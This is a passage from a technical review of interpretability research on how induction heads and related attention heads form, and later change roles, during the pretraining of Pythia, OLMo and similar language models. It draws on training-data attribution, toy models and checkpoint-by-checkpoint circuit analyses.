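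They also compared several public text collections. These are the averages for passages of 1,024 tokens, using the tokenizer from GPT-2:

| Collection | Frequency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| CC-100, used in the main experiments | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| FineWeb | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Dolma | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| The Pile, used for Pythia | 0.67 | 0.54 |

The Pile is much more repetitive than the other collections, although it also varies most from passage to passage. More repetition gives a steeper climb in the small models, which might help explain why Pythia 1B, trained on the Pile, had at least five strong induction heads early on, while OLMo 1B, trained on data from Dolma, never reached five. The two models differ in too many other ways to be sure, and nobody in this study trained the same model on both collections.

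### Settings in which no heads form

No induction heads formed on natural text with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens. More than 95 percent of passages this short contain no repeated pair, so there is almost no repetition to learn from. Raw scores can be misleading at these lengths because a head with only four tokens in its context will often attend to the right one by chance. In simulations of random attention, a score had to reach 0.72 to stand out from chance with a context of four tokens, and 0.16 with a context of 16.

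A further experiment used fully artificial languages to find out what else the heads need. The languages differed in whether each token affects the probabilities for the next one, whether tokens fall into categories whose members have similar followers, and whether a few tokens are much more common than the rest, as in natural language.

When the current token had no influence on the next one, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with repetition frequency and reliability both at 0.9. When it did have an influence, induction heads formed for all the languages with both values at 0.9 and for none with both at 0.1. The languages' other properties mattered only near the boundary between repetition levels that produced heads and levels that did not. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only for the language that had both categories and a natural, very uneven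 distribution of token frequencies.

The first of these results depends on the measure. Some models trained on data with high repetition but no underlying link between neighbouring tokens had low prefix-matching scores but did well on logit attribution and associative recall. These models may copy in another way, but Aoyama and colleagues could not explain the mismatch. These negative results all come from runs of a billion tokens, so they don't rule out heads that would form later.

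### Earlier formation and final loss

The results do not support choosing settings that make induction heads form as early as possible. With a context of 1,024 tokens and a fixed budget of a billion tokens, increasing the batch size improved the final validation loss only up to 64. Beyond that, the loss got worse, even though the heads still formed in fewer updates. Above a batch size of 128, the date of formation hardly changed.

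Aoyama and colleagues relate this to critical batch size. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of which way to change the weights, but this improvement levels off. With a fixed number of tokens, a larger batch also means fewer updates. The model trained with batches of 512 sequences gets only about 1,900 updates, and its induction heads emerge after about 800.

At a batch size of 128, the loss also first improved and then worsened as the context size increased. The researchers tested all the models on 64-token passages, so a model with a longer context could not do better just by seeing more text. Because the training settings affect both the date of formation and the loss, these results don't show that early induction heads help or harm the final model.

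### Tracing the heads to training examples

Aoyama and colleagues changed the overall statistics of the text. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for the particular passages that push a head towards induction. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if training gave one example slightly more weight.

For a passage $z$ and a head with weights $\theta_h$, the estimate is

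$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} f^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_{\theta_h} L(z)$$

Here $L(z)$ is the loss on the passage, and $f$ measures how strongly the head raises the logits of the correct tokens on repeated random sequences. $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves as the weights change. $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$ estimates the direction the head's weights would move if the passage counted more in training. Its dot product with the gradient of $f$ estimates how much this movement would increase $f$. A positive score means the passage should strengthen the head's induction behavior.

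The derivation assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, which is not true early in training. The exact Hessian is also too large to compute, so Chen and colleagues approximate it. The scores are therefore best used to pick candidates, and the evidence comes from the retraining experiments.

Researchers retrained the four smallest Pythia models, from 14 to 160 million parameters, with the original settings and data order, saving checkpoints more often than in the public release. For each model, they chose one strong induction head and scored every training passage from a window around its formation, about 0.8 to 1.2 million passages. They then retrained the models in two ways. In the deletion runs, they discarded the gradients from roughly the top-scoring 10 percent of passages. In the repetition runs, they trained the model on the highest-scoring passages an extra time shortly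 before or during the head's formation.

Deleting these passages delayed or weakened the head's formation, and repeating them sped it up. Deleting or repeating the same number of random passages had little effect. The experiments gave similar results for previous-token heads. These results are strong evidence that particular training examples affect when the heads form, at least in small models.

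The passages with the highest influence scores included XML files, computer code, LaTeX, database records and meaningless strings in which the same few characters repeat. Repeated pairs alone don't seem to explain the effect. In a control experiment, the researchers inserted text with the same repeated pairs and triples, and it helped less than those passages did. Perhaps the distance between repetitions or the surrounding text also matters.

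Chen and colleagues then used a language model to extract about 900 templates from the top passages and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this artificial text raised the induction score at the end of the formation window by 10 to 16 percent in the four models. For example, the 14-million-parameter model's score rose from 0.432 to 0.485.

The models' in-context learning scores changed in the same direction as their induction heads. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. The experiment shows that the passages affect both the heads and the scores, but the models may also learn other ways to use context from repetitive text. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible.

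Head scores eventually reached similar levels in the deletion and repetition runs, so the passages affected how quickly the heads formed more than whether they formed. But individual heads could respond quite differently. In the 160-million-parameter model, some weakened while others strengthened.

The method also picked out repetitive passages for OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers did not retrain those models, so it is unknown whether deleting the passages would delay induction heads at that scale.

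The formation windows raise a problem for the claim that model size has no effect. All four Pythia models use the same batch and context size, but the windows for their induction heads end at different steps:

| Model | Previous-token head: end of window | Induction head: end of window |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 1,199 | 1,999 |
| Pythia 31M | 1,099 | 1,199 |
| Pythia 70M | 899 | 999 |
| Pythia 160M | 699 | 799 |

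The smallest model takes about 2.5 times as long as the largest. This does not directly contradict the formula, because the formula predicts the onset, while the windows end when a head is already fairly strong. The formula also includes no models below 50 million parameters. Very small models may be slower, with the effect fading as model size increases.

### Why the change is abrupt

Chen and colleagues found no sign that the sudden rise happens because the model reaches some especially helpful text at that point. The high-influence passages were spread evenly through the window. When they replaced those from steps 1,400 to 1,500 of the 14-million-parameter model's training with passages from earlier or later steps, the replacements worked too. The induction score kept rising even when the model ignored a random 95 percent of the passages.

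A steady supply of helpful text can still produce a sudden change if the parts of a mechanism depend on each other. Suppose that a mechanism needs two parts with strengths $a$ and $b$, and that its output is their product. Training tries to bring the output to 1 by minimising $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$. Gradient descent then changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1-ab)$$

and changes $b$ in the same way. While $b$ is close to zero, improving $a$ brings almost no benefit, and the reverse is also true. If both start at 0.001, the output takes 5.8 units of time to reach 0.1 and then only another 2.2 to reach 0.9. Nothing in the data changes during that time.

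This is a toy example, but an induction head similarly depends on a previous-token head. In all four of Chen and colleagues' models, the previous-token head's window ends before the induction head's, in three cases by just 100 steps.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues studied this process in a much simpler setting. Their model reads a list of items and labels, then has to give the label for one of the items. It has two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs. They proved that, under certain assumptions, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is. In their experiments, three of these accounted for the induction head, one each for the previous-token, matching and copying steps.

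When the researchers allowed only these three quantities to change, the model learned the task in almost the same way, and slightly faster. They also report that the three always emerge in a particular order. The loss drops as the full mechanism forms.

Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, used sequences in which the current symbol determines the probabilities for the next one. These probabilities vary, so the model must infer them from context. As Aoyama and colleagues summarise the results, the models first treat all symbols as equally likely. They then predict from how often each symbol has occurred, and finally from which symbols have followed the current one. The last stage requires induction heads. A model can therefore use a simpler rule for some time before it changes to a better one.

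Both studies help explain how ordinary training can produce a sudden change, but their timing does not carry over to natural text. In the task used by Muşat and colleagues, learning time grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context makes learning take about four times as long. In natural text, doubling the context reduces the number of updates needed, by about 35 percent according to the formula.

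A longer context gives the model more repetitions to learn from in natural text, where it makes a prediction at every token. In the list task, the model makes only one scored prediction per sequence, and each extra pair is another wrong answer to avoid. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that at very long contexts, the difficulty of finding the right token may still outweigh the benefit of more repetitions in natural text. Some of their longest-context runs show possible signs of this, but they don't consider the evidence strong enough to confirm it.

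Muşat and colleagues' proof also assumes that all weights start at zero and that every update uses the average over all possible data. Real models start with random weights, learn from limited batches and have many heads that could take on the same job. They can also lower their loss by learning grammar, facts and common phrases, while the list task has little to learn apart from copying.

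## First evidence that heads change while the behaviour stays

A head that forms early in training may not keep its function. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues gave the first clear evidence of this from full pretraining runs. They found that individual heads in Pythia models lost their functions and other heads took over, while task performance hardly changed. Their clearest examples are not induction heads, but a year later Yin and Steinhardt partly filled that gap by following heads that began as induction heads and became function-vector heads.

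### Finding a circuit at every checkpoint

A circuit is the small part of a network that does most of the work on a given task. Most research on circuits looks only at finished models, and Tigges and colleagues wanted to know whether a circuit found at one point in training still describes the model later. They searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at all 154 checkpoints, on four simple tasks:

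| Task | Example | Right continuation | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary, not John | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | he, not she | 70 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | a number above 32 | 200 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | are, not is | 200 |

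Each example has a corrupted version that steers the model towards a different answer. In the first example's corrupted version, Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is John.

The search treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge connects two nodes if the output of one feeds the other. To find out how much an edge matters, a researcher could replace what it carries with the value from the corrupted twin and see how much performance drops. Doing this for every edge at every checkpoint would take too long, so Tigges and colleagues used an approximation called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients:

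$$s(u \to v) \approx (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M_k$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of node $u$ on the normal example and $z'_u$ is its output on the twin. The gradient $\nabla_v M_k$ measures how strongly performance responds to the input of node $v$, and the method averages it over $m$ points between the two examples. The researchers then ranked the edges by absolute score and looked for the smallest set, up to 5 percent of all edges, that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance when they corrupted everything else.

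The 80 percent rule ensures that a circuit does most of the task, but it lets the search leave out heads that contribute to the rest. A head close to the cut-off can therefore enter or leave the circuit without changing much.

### Two replacements in Pythia-160m

Tigges and colleagues scored the heads in each circuit for four functions and added up the scores for each function. Some of these totals fell later in training even though performance did not. To find out why, they followed up to five of the strongest heads for each function in the 160-million-parameter model, which has 12 layers of 12 heads.

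A name-mover head attends to the right name in the indirect-object task and copies it to the output. Head (4,6) (layer 4, head 6, both counted from zero) became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens. It suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion tokens, a tenth of the way through training.

A successor head raises the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". The model's main successor head, (5,9), lost this function towards the end of training, as the function strengthened in head (11,0). The two heads can't do exactly the same job in the network, because six more layers can use the output of (5,9), while (11,0) is in the last layer and no later head can use its output.

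Tigges and colleagues scored both of these functions by what a head writes, regardless of where it attends. For name-mover heads, they took the model's internal vector for each name, passed it through the head's output weights and checked whether the same name was among the top five resulting logits. The score is the share of names that pass this test. They scored successor heads in a similar way, from the weights alone.

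The top-five rule may also make the change in (4,6) look more sudden than it was. If many names dropped from fifth place to sixth at about the same time, the score would fall sharply after only a small change in the weights.

The timing of the successor heads suggests that one replaced the other, but the researchers did not test this, for example by removing (5,9) early to see whether (11,0) took over sooner. They suggest that self-repair may explain the stable performance and leave the question to later work.

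The evidence is weaker for induction heads. Tigges and colleagues report in general terms that heads in Pythia-160m often lose their function and that others take their place, but they don't name an induction head that did so. Their induction score also measures attention rather than output, so the two documented replacements don't by themselves show that induction heads are replaced in the same way.

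### Whether the model kept the same algorithm

If different heads do a task, the model may also be doing the task in a different way. Tigges and colleagues tested this on the indirect-object task, which researchers had already analysed in detail in GPT-2. They first worked out the steps in the finished Pythia-160m:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Larger Pythia models also use duplicate-token heads for this.
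2. S-inhibition heads, named after the subject of the sentence, pass this information on and steer the name-mover heads away from "John".
3. The name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the logit of "John".

They then went back through the checkpoints and measured how much of each connection the known types of head explained. The method, path patching, replaces one head's output with its value on a corrupted example, lets the change reach only chosen later heads or the output, and records the effect on the logit difference between the two names. If $e_h$ is the effect of head $h$ and $K$ is the set of heads of the expected types, the share explained is

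$$\frac{\sum_{h \in K} |e_h|}{\sum_{h} |e_h|}$$

where the lower sum covers every head that could affect the connection. If a new kind of head took over one of the steps, the share should fall.

| Connection | Which heads count | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| To the output | Heads with a name-copying or copy-suppression score above 10 percent | Above 70 percent |
| To the name-mover heads | Heads that pass three tests for S-inhibition | Generally above 50 percent |
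| To the S-inhibition heads | Heads with an above-average induction or duplicate-token score | Generally above 50 percent |

A head passes the S-inhibition tests only if removing the positional information it supplies lowers the logit difference and makes the name-mover heads attend less to "Mary" and more to "John".

In Pythia-160m, the researchers tested every checkpoint after all the head types had appeared. In the larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, they tested about a third of the checkpoints. They left out the 70-million-parameter model because it never learned the task. The shares stayed roughly level in every model tested, with no large shift when individual heads changed function.

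This is also the paper's best evidence about induction heads after they form. Pythia-160m has no duplicate-token heads in this circuit, so the circuit's first step relies on induction heads alone. As a group, these heads kept supplying a similar share of the information that reaches the S-inhibition heads. The test doesn't require the group to contain the same heads at each checkpoint.

### What a test by head type could miss

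A flat share rules out a complete takeover by some unknown kind of head. It is much weaker evidence against smaller changes, partly because a share of 50 or 60 percent leaves 40 or 50 percent unexplained. One unknown mechanism could replace another within that remainder without changing the share.

In the larger models, the test also combines induction heads and duplicate-token heads. If a model shifted its reliance from one type to the other, its method would change but the combined share might not. Xu later found that some former induction heads become duplicate-token heads and still matter for induction, which makes such a shift plausible.

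The requirement for an induction head is also low. Suppose that 5 of Pythia-160m's 144 heads have an induction score of 0.8 and the other 139 have a score of 0.01. The average is then about 0.04, so a head that puts 5 percent of its attention on the induction target is above average. Tigges and colleagues also inspected attention patterns by hand, which should remove some of the weak cases, but an important head could lose most of its induction behaviour and still count as an induction head.

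The formula also uses absolute effects, so a head that helps and a head that hurts by the same amount count equally. The researchers say they included only heads whose removal lowered the logit difference, which should prevent this problem, but their more detailed description lists "negative name-mover heads" among the types that count. If the total includes these heads, a head could switch from supporting the right name to opposing it without changing the share.

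A later study of the same task shows that models with similar accuracy can differ in how many heads carry the answer. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) took the outputs of a few heads from a prompt with a different answer and inserted them at the last token. They looked for the smallest set of heads that made the model switch to that other answer. Six GPT-2-type models all had an accuracy between 98.9 and 99.8 percent, but switching the answer more than 90 percent of the time took three heads in the original GPT-2 small and two in each of the other five models.

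With a stricter threshold of 95 percent, the number in one language model went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training. This does not necessarily mean that the algorithm changed. He and colleagues point out that the count changes when a set's success rate moves from slightly above 95 percent at one checkpoint to slightly below it at the next. Still, the changing count means that stable accuracy is poor evidence for a stable circuit.

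A model may also use several methods at once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites the Pythia findings alongside evidence that networks can run more than one algorithm for the same task. If a model used two methods throughout training and gradually relied more on one, a test built around the model's main algorithm at the end of training could easily miss the shift. Tigges and colleagues limit their claim to simple tasks and expect that harder ones, which a model can solve in more ways, may behave differently.

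### How much the circuits overlap

The replacements in Pythia-160m are individual cases. To measure change more broadly, Tigges and colleagues calculated the Jaccard overlap between each circuit's nodes and those of the circuits at earlier checkpoints, then smoothed the results by giving recent values more weight.

Larger models had a higher average overlap and fewer sudden drops. The 70- and 160-million-parameter models were the most volatile. When the researchers instead compared each circuit with the final one, without smoothing, they saw components swapping in and out throughout training, even as the circuits gradually became more similar to it. The overlap between edges, weighted by importance, rose more smoothly and stayed high at the end. So the components that come and go are probably often the less important ones.

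Larger models may be more stable partly because their circuits are larger. Circuit size increased with model size on all four tasks, with correlations from 0.6 to 0.9. Swapping one component in a circuit of 10 leaves 9 shared components out of 11 distinct ones, an overlap of 0.82. In a circuit of 50, one swap leaves 49 out of 51, an overlap of 0.96. The same number of swaps therefore reduces the overlap less in a larger circuit.

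The overlap is also an imprecise measure of how much the attention heads change, because the nodes include MLP blocks. Two circuits in Pythia-160m could each contain all 12 MLP blocks and 8 heads, with no heads in common. They would share 12 of 28 distinct nodes, an overlap of 0.43, even though every head had changed. The overlap may instead exaggerate the change in heads for the gendered-pronoun task, where the researchers saw large changes late in training. That task relies mostly on MLP blocks, so those changes may have little to do with heads.

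Without a comparison, it is hard to judge how much overlap counts as stable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) provides one for five newer models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. It uses the same scoring method but selects the top 10 percent of nodes for each example instead of searching for a minimal circuit. Circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while circuits found for the same task with two different methods had an overlap of only 0.23. Much of the overlap between tasks came from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were MLP blocks, and one of the three heads was an attention sink.

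These figures don't apply directly to Pythia, but they show that a moderately high overlap can come from general-purpose components that almost every task needs. The search method can also produce a low overlap. Tigges and colleagues did not report how much two circuits overlap when they are found at the same checkpoint from different examples. That comparison would have shown how much of the apparent change over time was noise.

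That noise might change during training. In OLMo 2 1B, Li and Subramani found that different examples of a task shared the most components within the first 32 billion tokens and shared fewer as training went on. If the same is true of Pythia, a circuit found using 70 examples would become less reliable at later checkpoints. Two late circuits could then differ more than two early ones, even if the model had not changed between checkpoints.

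### Induction heads that become function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt provide the missing evidence about induction heads. They studied 12 models, including seven Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) trained on text with near-duplicates removed. They compared eight checkpoints of each Pythia model and gave every head an induction score and a function-vector score.

The function-vector score measures whether a head's output tells the model which task to do. For a task such as giving the opposite of a word, the researchers first recorded the head's average output $\bar{a}$ over normal prompts with ten examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might come with "short", and inserted the recorded average into the model:

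$$S_{FV}(h) = f(\tilde{p} \mid h := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for the right answer $y$. The score is high if the head's usual output helps the model recover the right answer when the examples are useless. The researchers averaged the score over many tasks, using 100 prompts per task.

The average score of the top induction heads rises early, near step 1,000, then levels off or falls slightly. The top function-vector heads appear near step 16,000, or about 34 billion tokens, and their scores keep rising until the end of training. Both dates are approximate, and a caption in the paper describes the function-vector score as rising only "slightly later" than the induction score, so the delay may be less clear-cut than it looks from the step numbers.

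Early in training, many of the heads that later became strong function-vector heads had high induction scores, comparable to those of heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. This is direct evidence from public pretraining runs that an early induction head can lose its induction behaviour and take on another role.

Yin and Steinhardt say that "many" heads changed in this way but don't give a number. It can't be large, because they count only the top 2 percent of heads in each model as function-vector heads, or about 60 heads across the seven Pythia models. In the smallest model, only one head qualifies, and its function-vector score is very low.

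They also found no head that changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. This is less surprising than it sounds, because function-vector scores were low everywhere until about step 16,000, so such a change could only have happened after that. The heads that ended as induction heads had low function-vector scores throughout.

An average over the top 2 percent of heads could easily hide these changes. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) selects the top 2 percent again at each checkpoint, so its average could stay level while the heads behind it change. Some of its models gained layers partway through training. In a 3-billion-parameter model, early additions disrupted both the induction and function-vector scores, which later recovered. The averages don't show whether the same heads recovered or new ones took over.

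### Which heads the finished model needs

To find out which heads matter for learning a task from examples, Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1 and 20 percent of the heads in the fully trained models, starting with those with the highest induction or function-vector scores. They replaced each head's output with its average across tasks, which disturbs the model less than setting it to zero. They then tested the models on 19 tasks, including 11 they had held out when calculating the function-vector scores and 8 new ones.

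Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered it more than removing random heads. Some heads score high on both measures, so the researchers repeated the test, sparing the top 2 percent of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads and the top 2 percent of induction heads when they removed function-vector heads.

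| Heads removed, with the exclusion rule | Few-shot accuracy | Gain from distant context |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Little more damage than removing random heads, in models above 1 billion parameters | Larger effect than function-vector heads, in models above 345 million |
| Function-vector heads | Large drop | Smaller effect, though the difference narrows with size |

Few-shot accuracy is accuracy after ten examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score measures the gain from distant context. The two measures depend on different heads, so the studies conflict much less than they appear to. Induction heads can matter for using earlier text in general but contribute little to learning a task from examples.

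The results for small models are less clear. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia, removing one type of head had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy to removing the other. In the smallest models, removing either type had no clear effect on the gain from distant context compared with removing random heads.

Removing a group of heads measures only their net effect, so a small drop in performance doesn't prove that each head does little. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) examined candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models on two families of artificial rules, and found that some heads supported the right answer while others opposed it. Removing the opposing heads improved accuracy in all six settings. Yin and Steinhardt chose their function-vector heads by how much each head helped, which should leave out most of the opposing heads. But they chose induction heads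 by attention alone, so that group could contain heads whose effects partly cancel.

The researchers also removed heads only from finished models, not during the period when the heads were changing. Few-shot accuracy starts to improve around when the induction heads form. By the reported dates, this is about 15,000 steps before the function-vector heads appear, so something else must support the early improvement. Induction heads are an obvious candidate. Repeating the ablations at, say, steps 4,000 and 64,000 would show whether the same behaviour came to depend on different heads.

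### Two explanations for the change

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. The first is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. The model learns the simpler induction mechanism first, which helps it develop the more complex function-vector mechanism, and some heads drop induction as the other becomes more useful. The second is that a function-vector head combines induction with some other mechanism. Its induction score would then fall because its attention serves several purposes, even though it still does induction.

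Yin and Steinhardt favour the early-version account, which fits the order in which the heads appear and the one-way change in individual heads. Function-vector heads also tend to be in slightly deeper layers, as one might expect if they do something more abstract. The main difficulty, which the researchers acknowledge, is that some function-vector heads have low induction scores throughout training. With eight checkpoints, the researchers could have missed a brief induction phase in some of these heads, but they have no evidence of one.

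Even in the heads that did change, the order of events doesn't show that induction was necessary. A head that already attends to useful earlier tokens might be a convenient place for a new function to develop, and without it the model might have used another head. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form. The penalty that Aoyama and Wilcox applied to induction-style attention could do this, but they used it in two-layer models. The test needs a model large enough to develop strong function-vector heads, and even the six-layer Pythia barely does.

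They argue against the combination account on the grounds that removing function-vector heads without high induction scores still does a lot of damage. This argument is weaker than it looks because they exempted only the top 2 percent of heads by induction score from removal. In most of the models, function-vector heads are typically around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. In a model with 1,024 heads, that means a rank of roughly 50 to 100, which is outside the exempted top 20. Many of the heads they removed as purely function-vector heads may therefore have done some induction, as the combination account predicts. How much they did depends on their actual scores, because most heads in these models score close to zero and even a high-ranking head could have a low score.

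A better objection to the combination account is that the induction test uses random tokens, which contain no task for a function-vector head to recognise. A head that did induction on repeated text and something else on lists of examples could therefore keep its full induction score. The decline in the score means that the head's attention to repeated random text changed. The combination account can still explain this, but only with the extra assumption that the two functions, which depend on the same weights, interfere with each other.

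Studies of fully trained models suggest that induction heads and function-vector heads may be more closely related than their scores imply. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue a pattern of abstract variables instead of exact tokens, and proposes that their outputs are a kind of function vector. If so, a head could move from ordinary induction to producing function vectors by applying much the same operation to more abstract information.

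*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested this idea in Google's Gemma 2 2B. The researchers extracted function vectors from prompts with ten examples of patterns such as ABA or ABB, then added them to prompts with no examples. Accuracy rose from 1 to 86 percent on ABA and from 11 to 89 percent on ABB. If the vector supplies what the symbolic induction heads normally produce, removing those heads should no longer matter. Removing them made no difference on ABB, but accuracy on ABA fell to 65 percent, so the vector replaced only part of what the heads do.

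Translation experiments suggest a clearer division of labour. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy exact tokens from "concept induction" heads, which copy a word's meaning. Transferring the outputs of function-vector heads from one translation prompt to another changed the language of the answer, while transferring those of concept induction heads changed its meaning. Translation needs both, so removing either type lowers accuracy by a similar amount despite their different roles.

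None of these three studies follows a head through training, so they can't show which conjecture explains the change in Pythia. Both conjectures also cover only one possible outcome. Yin and Steinhardt followed heads that ranked near the top as induction or function-vector heads, apparently at the end of training. That selection would leave out any early induction head that became an attention sink or stopped doing anything useful.

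## Following every head through training, and what the retired heads become

Xu (2026) rescored every head in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE at each selected checkpoint to catch early induction heads that later stopped doing induction. In Pythia and OLMoE, more than half of the first induction heads no longer passed the induction test at the end of training. Some had become attention sinks, and removing these no longer affected induction. Others had become duplicate-token heads, and at least one of these still mattered.

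### Comparing the first and final sets

Xu's first set contains every head that passes the selectivity threshold of 50 at the earliest checkpoint where any head does. The final set contains every head that passes at the end of training. The Jaccard overlap between the two sets is 0.33 for both Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and 0.29 for OLMoE.

Pythia's figure is easy to check by hand. Five heads pass at 6.3 billion tokens and three at the end, and two heads are in both sets. There are therefore 5 + 3 − 2 = 6 distinct heads, which gives

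$$J = \frac{2}{6} \approx 0.33$$

Xu reports the final counts for all three models. The early counts below are inferred from the reported overlaps and the heads Xu describes.

| Model | First set | Final set | In both | Distinct heads | Overlap | First heads that stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 | 2 of 5 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMoE | 5 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 0.29 | 2 of 5 |

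OLMo has the same Jaccard overlap as Pythia, but its one early head stays and two others join it, so no head loses the job. Jaccard overlap falls when heads join as well as when they leave, so the last column better shows whether the same heads keep the job.

The overlaps are low but well above chance. Sets of five and three heads drawn at random from Pythia's 128 would share 0.12 heads on average.

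With so few heads, small choices change the overlap. Xu found overlaps between 0.2 and 0.5 when varying the threshold from 30 to 100. One of the heads that drop out of Pythia's set, L5·H7, ends just below the threshold of 50. If it had stayed above, the final set would have four heads, three of them from the first set, and the overlap would be 3/6, or 0.5.

The measured overlap also depends on the first checkpoint. Xu's main analysis skips step 1,000, when Pythia already had a strong induction head. If only one head had passed at step 1,000, starting there would have given an overlap of either one third or zero, depending on whether that head was in the final set. For OLMoE, any changes before 20 billion tokens are invisible.

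### The heads that left and the heads that joined

The clearest changes are much too large to be an effect of the threshold:

| Model | Head | Induction selectivity in the first set's checkpoint | At the end | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | L7·H15 | 165 | 3 | Became a duplicate-token head |
| OLMoE | L6·H1 | 156 | 1 | Became a duplicate-token head |
| OLMoE | L10·H2 | 59 | 20 | Became an attention sink |
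| Pythia 1B | L5·H7 | 164 | Just below 50 | Classed as an attention sink |
| Pythia 1B | L7·H0 | Below 50 | 113 | Joined |
| OLMoE | L9·H8 | 25 | 165 | Joined |
| OLMo 1B | L12·H8 | 1 | 56 | Joined |

L7·H15 and L6·H1 were OLMoE's two most selective induction heads at 20 billion tokens. A selectivity of 165 probably means a head puts about 39 percent of its attention on the induction target, and a selectivity of 3 means about 1 percent.

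L5·H7 is a less clear case. At 6.3 billion tokens it was almost as selective as L4·H4, which remained Pythia's strongest induction head to the end. Xu describes L5·H7 as decaying to the threshold, but also includes it among three heads that became sinks and do no work relevant to induction. A head just below the threshold still puts about 16 percent of its attention on the induction target, so its attention pattern has weakened considerably but hasn't disappeared.

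Xu's definition of a "sink" is also broader than usual. Xu assigns a head to a class if its selectivity for that class is at least 30 and higher than for any other class. A head can therefore count as a sink with only about 11 percent of its attention on the first token. Pythia's three departing heads end with first-token selectivities of 83 to 184, or roughly 25 to 42 percent of their attention. OLMoE's L10·H2 reaches 585, or about 70 percent, which is closer to the usual meaning of an attention sink.

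### Why most of the final heads are already present

In the same study, Xu reports that two thirds of the final heads have appeared within the first 0.3 to 2 percent of training. This apparent stability is compatible with the low overlaps because the two figures measure different things.

At 6.3 billion tokens, or 2 percent of its training, Pythia already has two of its three final induction heads, so recall is two thirds. But five heads pass the test at that point, and only two of them are in the final set, so precision is two fifths.

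Xu suggests that researchers can therefore find most of a model's induction circuit before training ends. The early set does contain most of the final heads, but it also includes strong heads that later drop out, so researchers can't tell which ones will stay. In Pythia, only one of the two strongest heads at 6.3 billion tokens stayed.

The remaining heads can take much longer to pass. All the final heads have passed by 80 billion tokens in Pythia and 1,677 billion in OLMoE, but in OLMo the last one passes only at the final checkpoint, after 3,048 billion tokens. Because each model has only three or four of these heads, each figure depends heavily on a single head.

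### Removing the heads that changed

A head can stop attending to the induction target and still help the model do induction in another way. To test for this, Xu removed groups of heads at the first set's checkpoint and again at the end of training, and measured how often the model's top prediction was right on the synthetic sequences. The z-score compares each result with those of four to eight random removals from the same layers:

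$$z = \frac{\Delta_{\text{group}} - \text{mean}(\Delta_{\text{random}})}{\text{sd}(\Delta_{\text{random}})}$$

$\Delta$ is the change in accuracy, in percentage points. A strongly negative z-score means that removing the group did much more damage than removing random heads. A dash means that Xu gives no figure.

| Model | Heads removed | Change at the first set's checkpoint | Change at the end | z at the end |
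|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Three that left and became sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Pythia 1B | Final induction heads | – | −3.8 | −2.9 |
| OLMoE | All that left | −10.3 | −4.0 | Below 0 |
| OLMoE | L6·H1 alone (now duplicate-token) | – | −3.1 | −5.5 |
| OLMoE | L10·H2 alone (now a sink) | – | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE | Those that joined late | −1.7 | −4.3 | Below 0 |
| OLMoE | L3·H15 alone (always duplicate-token) | – | −3.2 | −5.6 |

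In Pythia, the three heads that stopped serving as induction heads were important early in training but had no measurable effect on this test at the end. The finished model's lower accuracy, 4.05 percent, does not fully explain this change, because removing its final induction heads still eliminated almost all of that accuracy. The test could therefore have detected a large effect from the three earlier heads.

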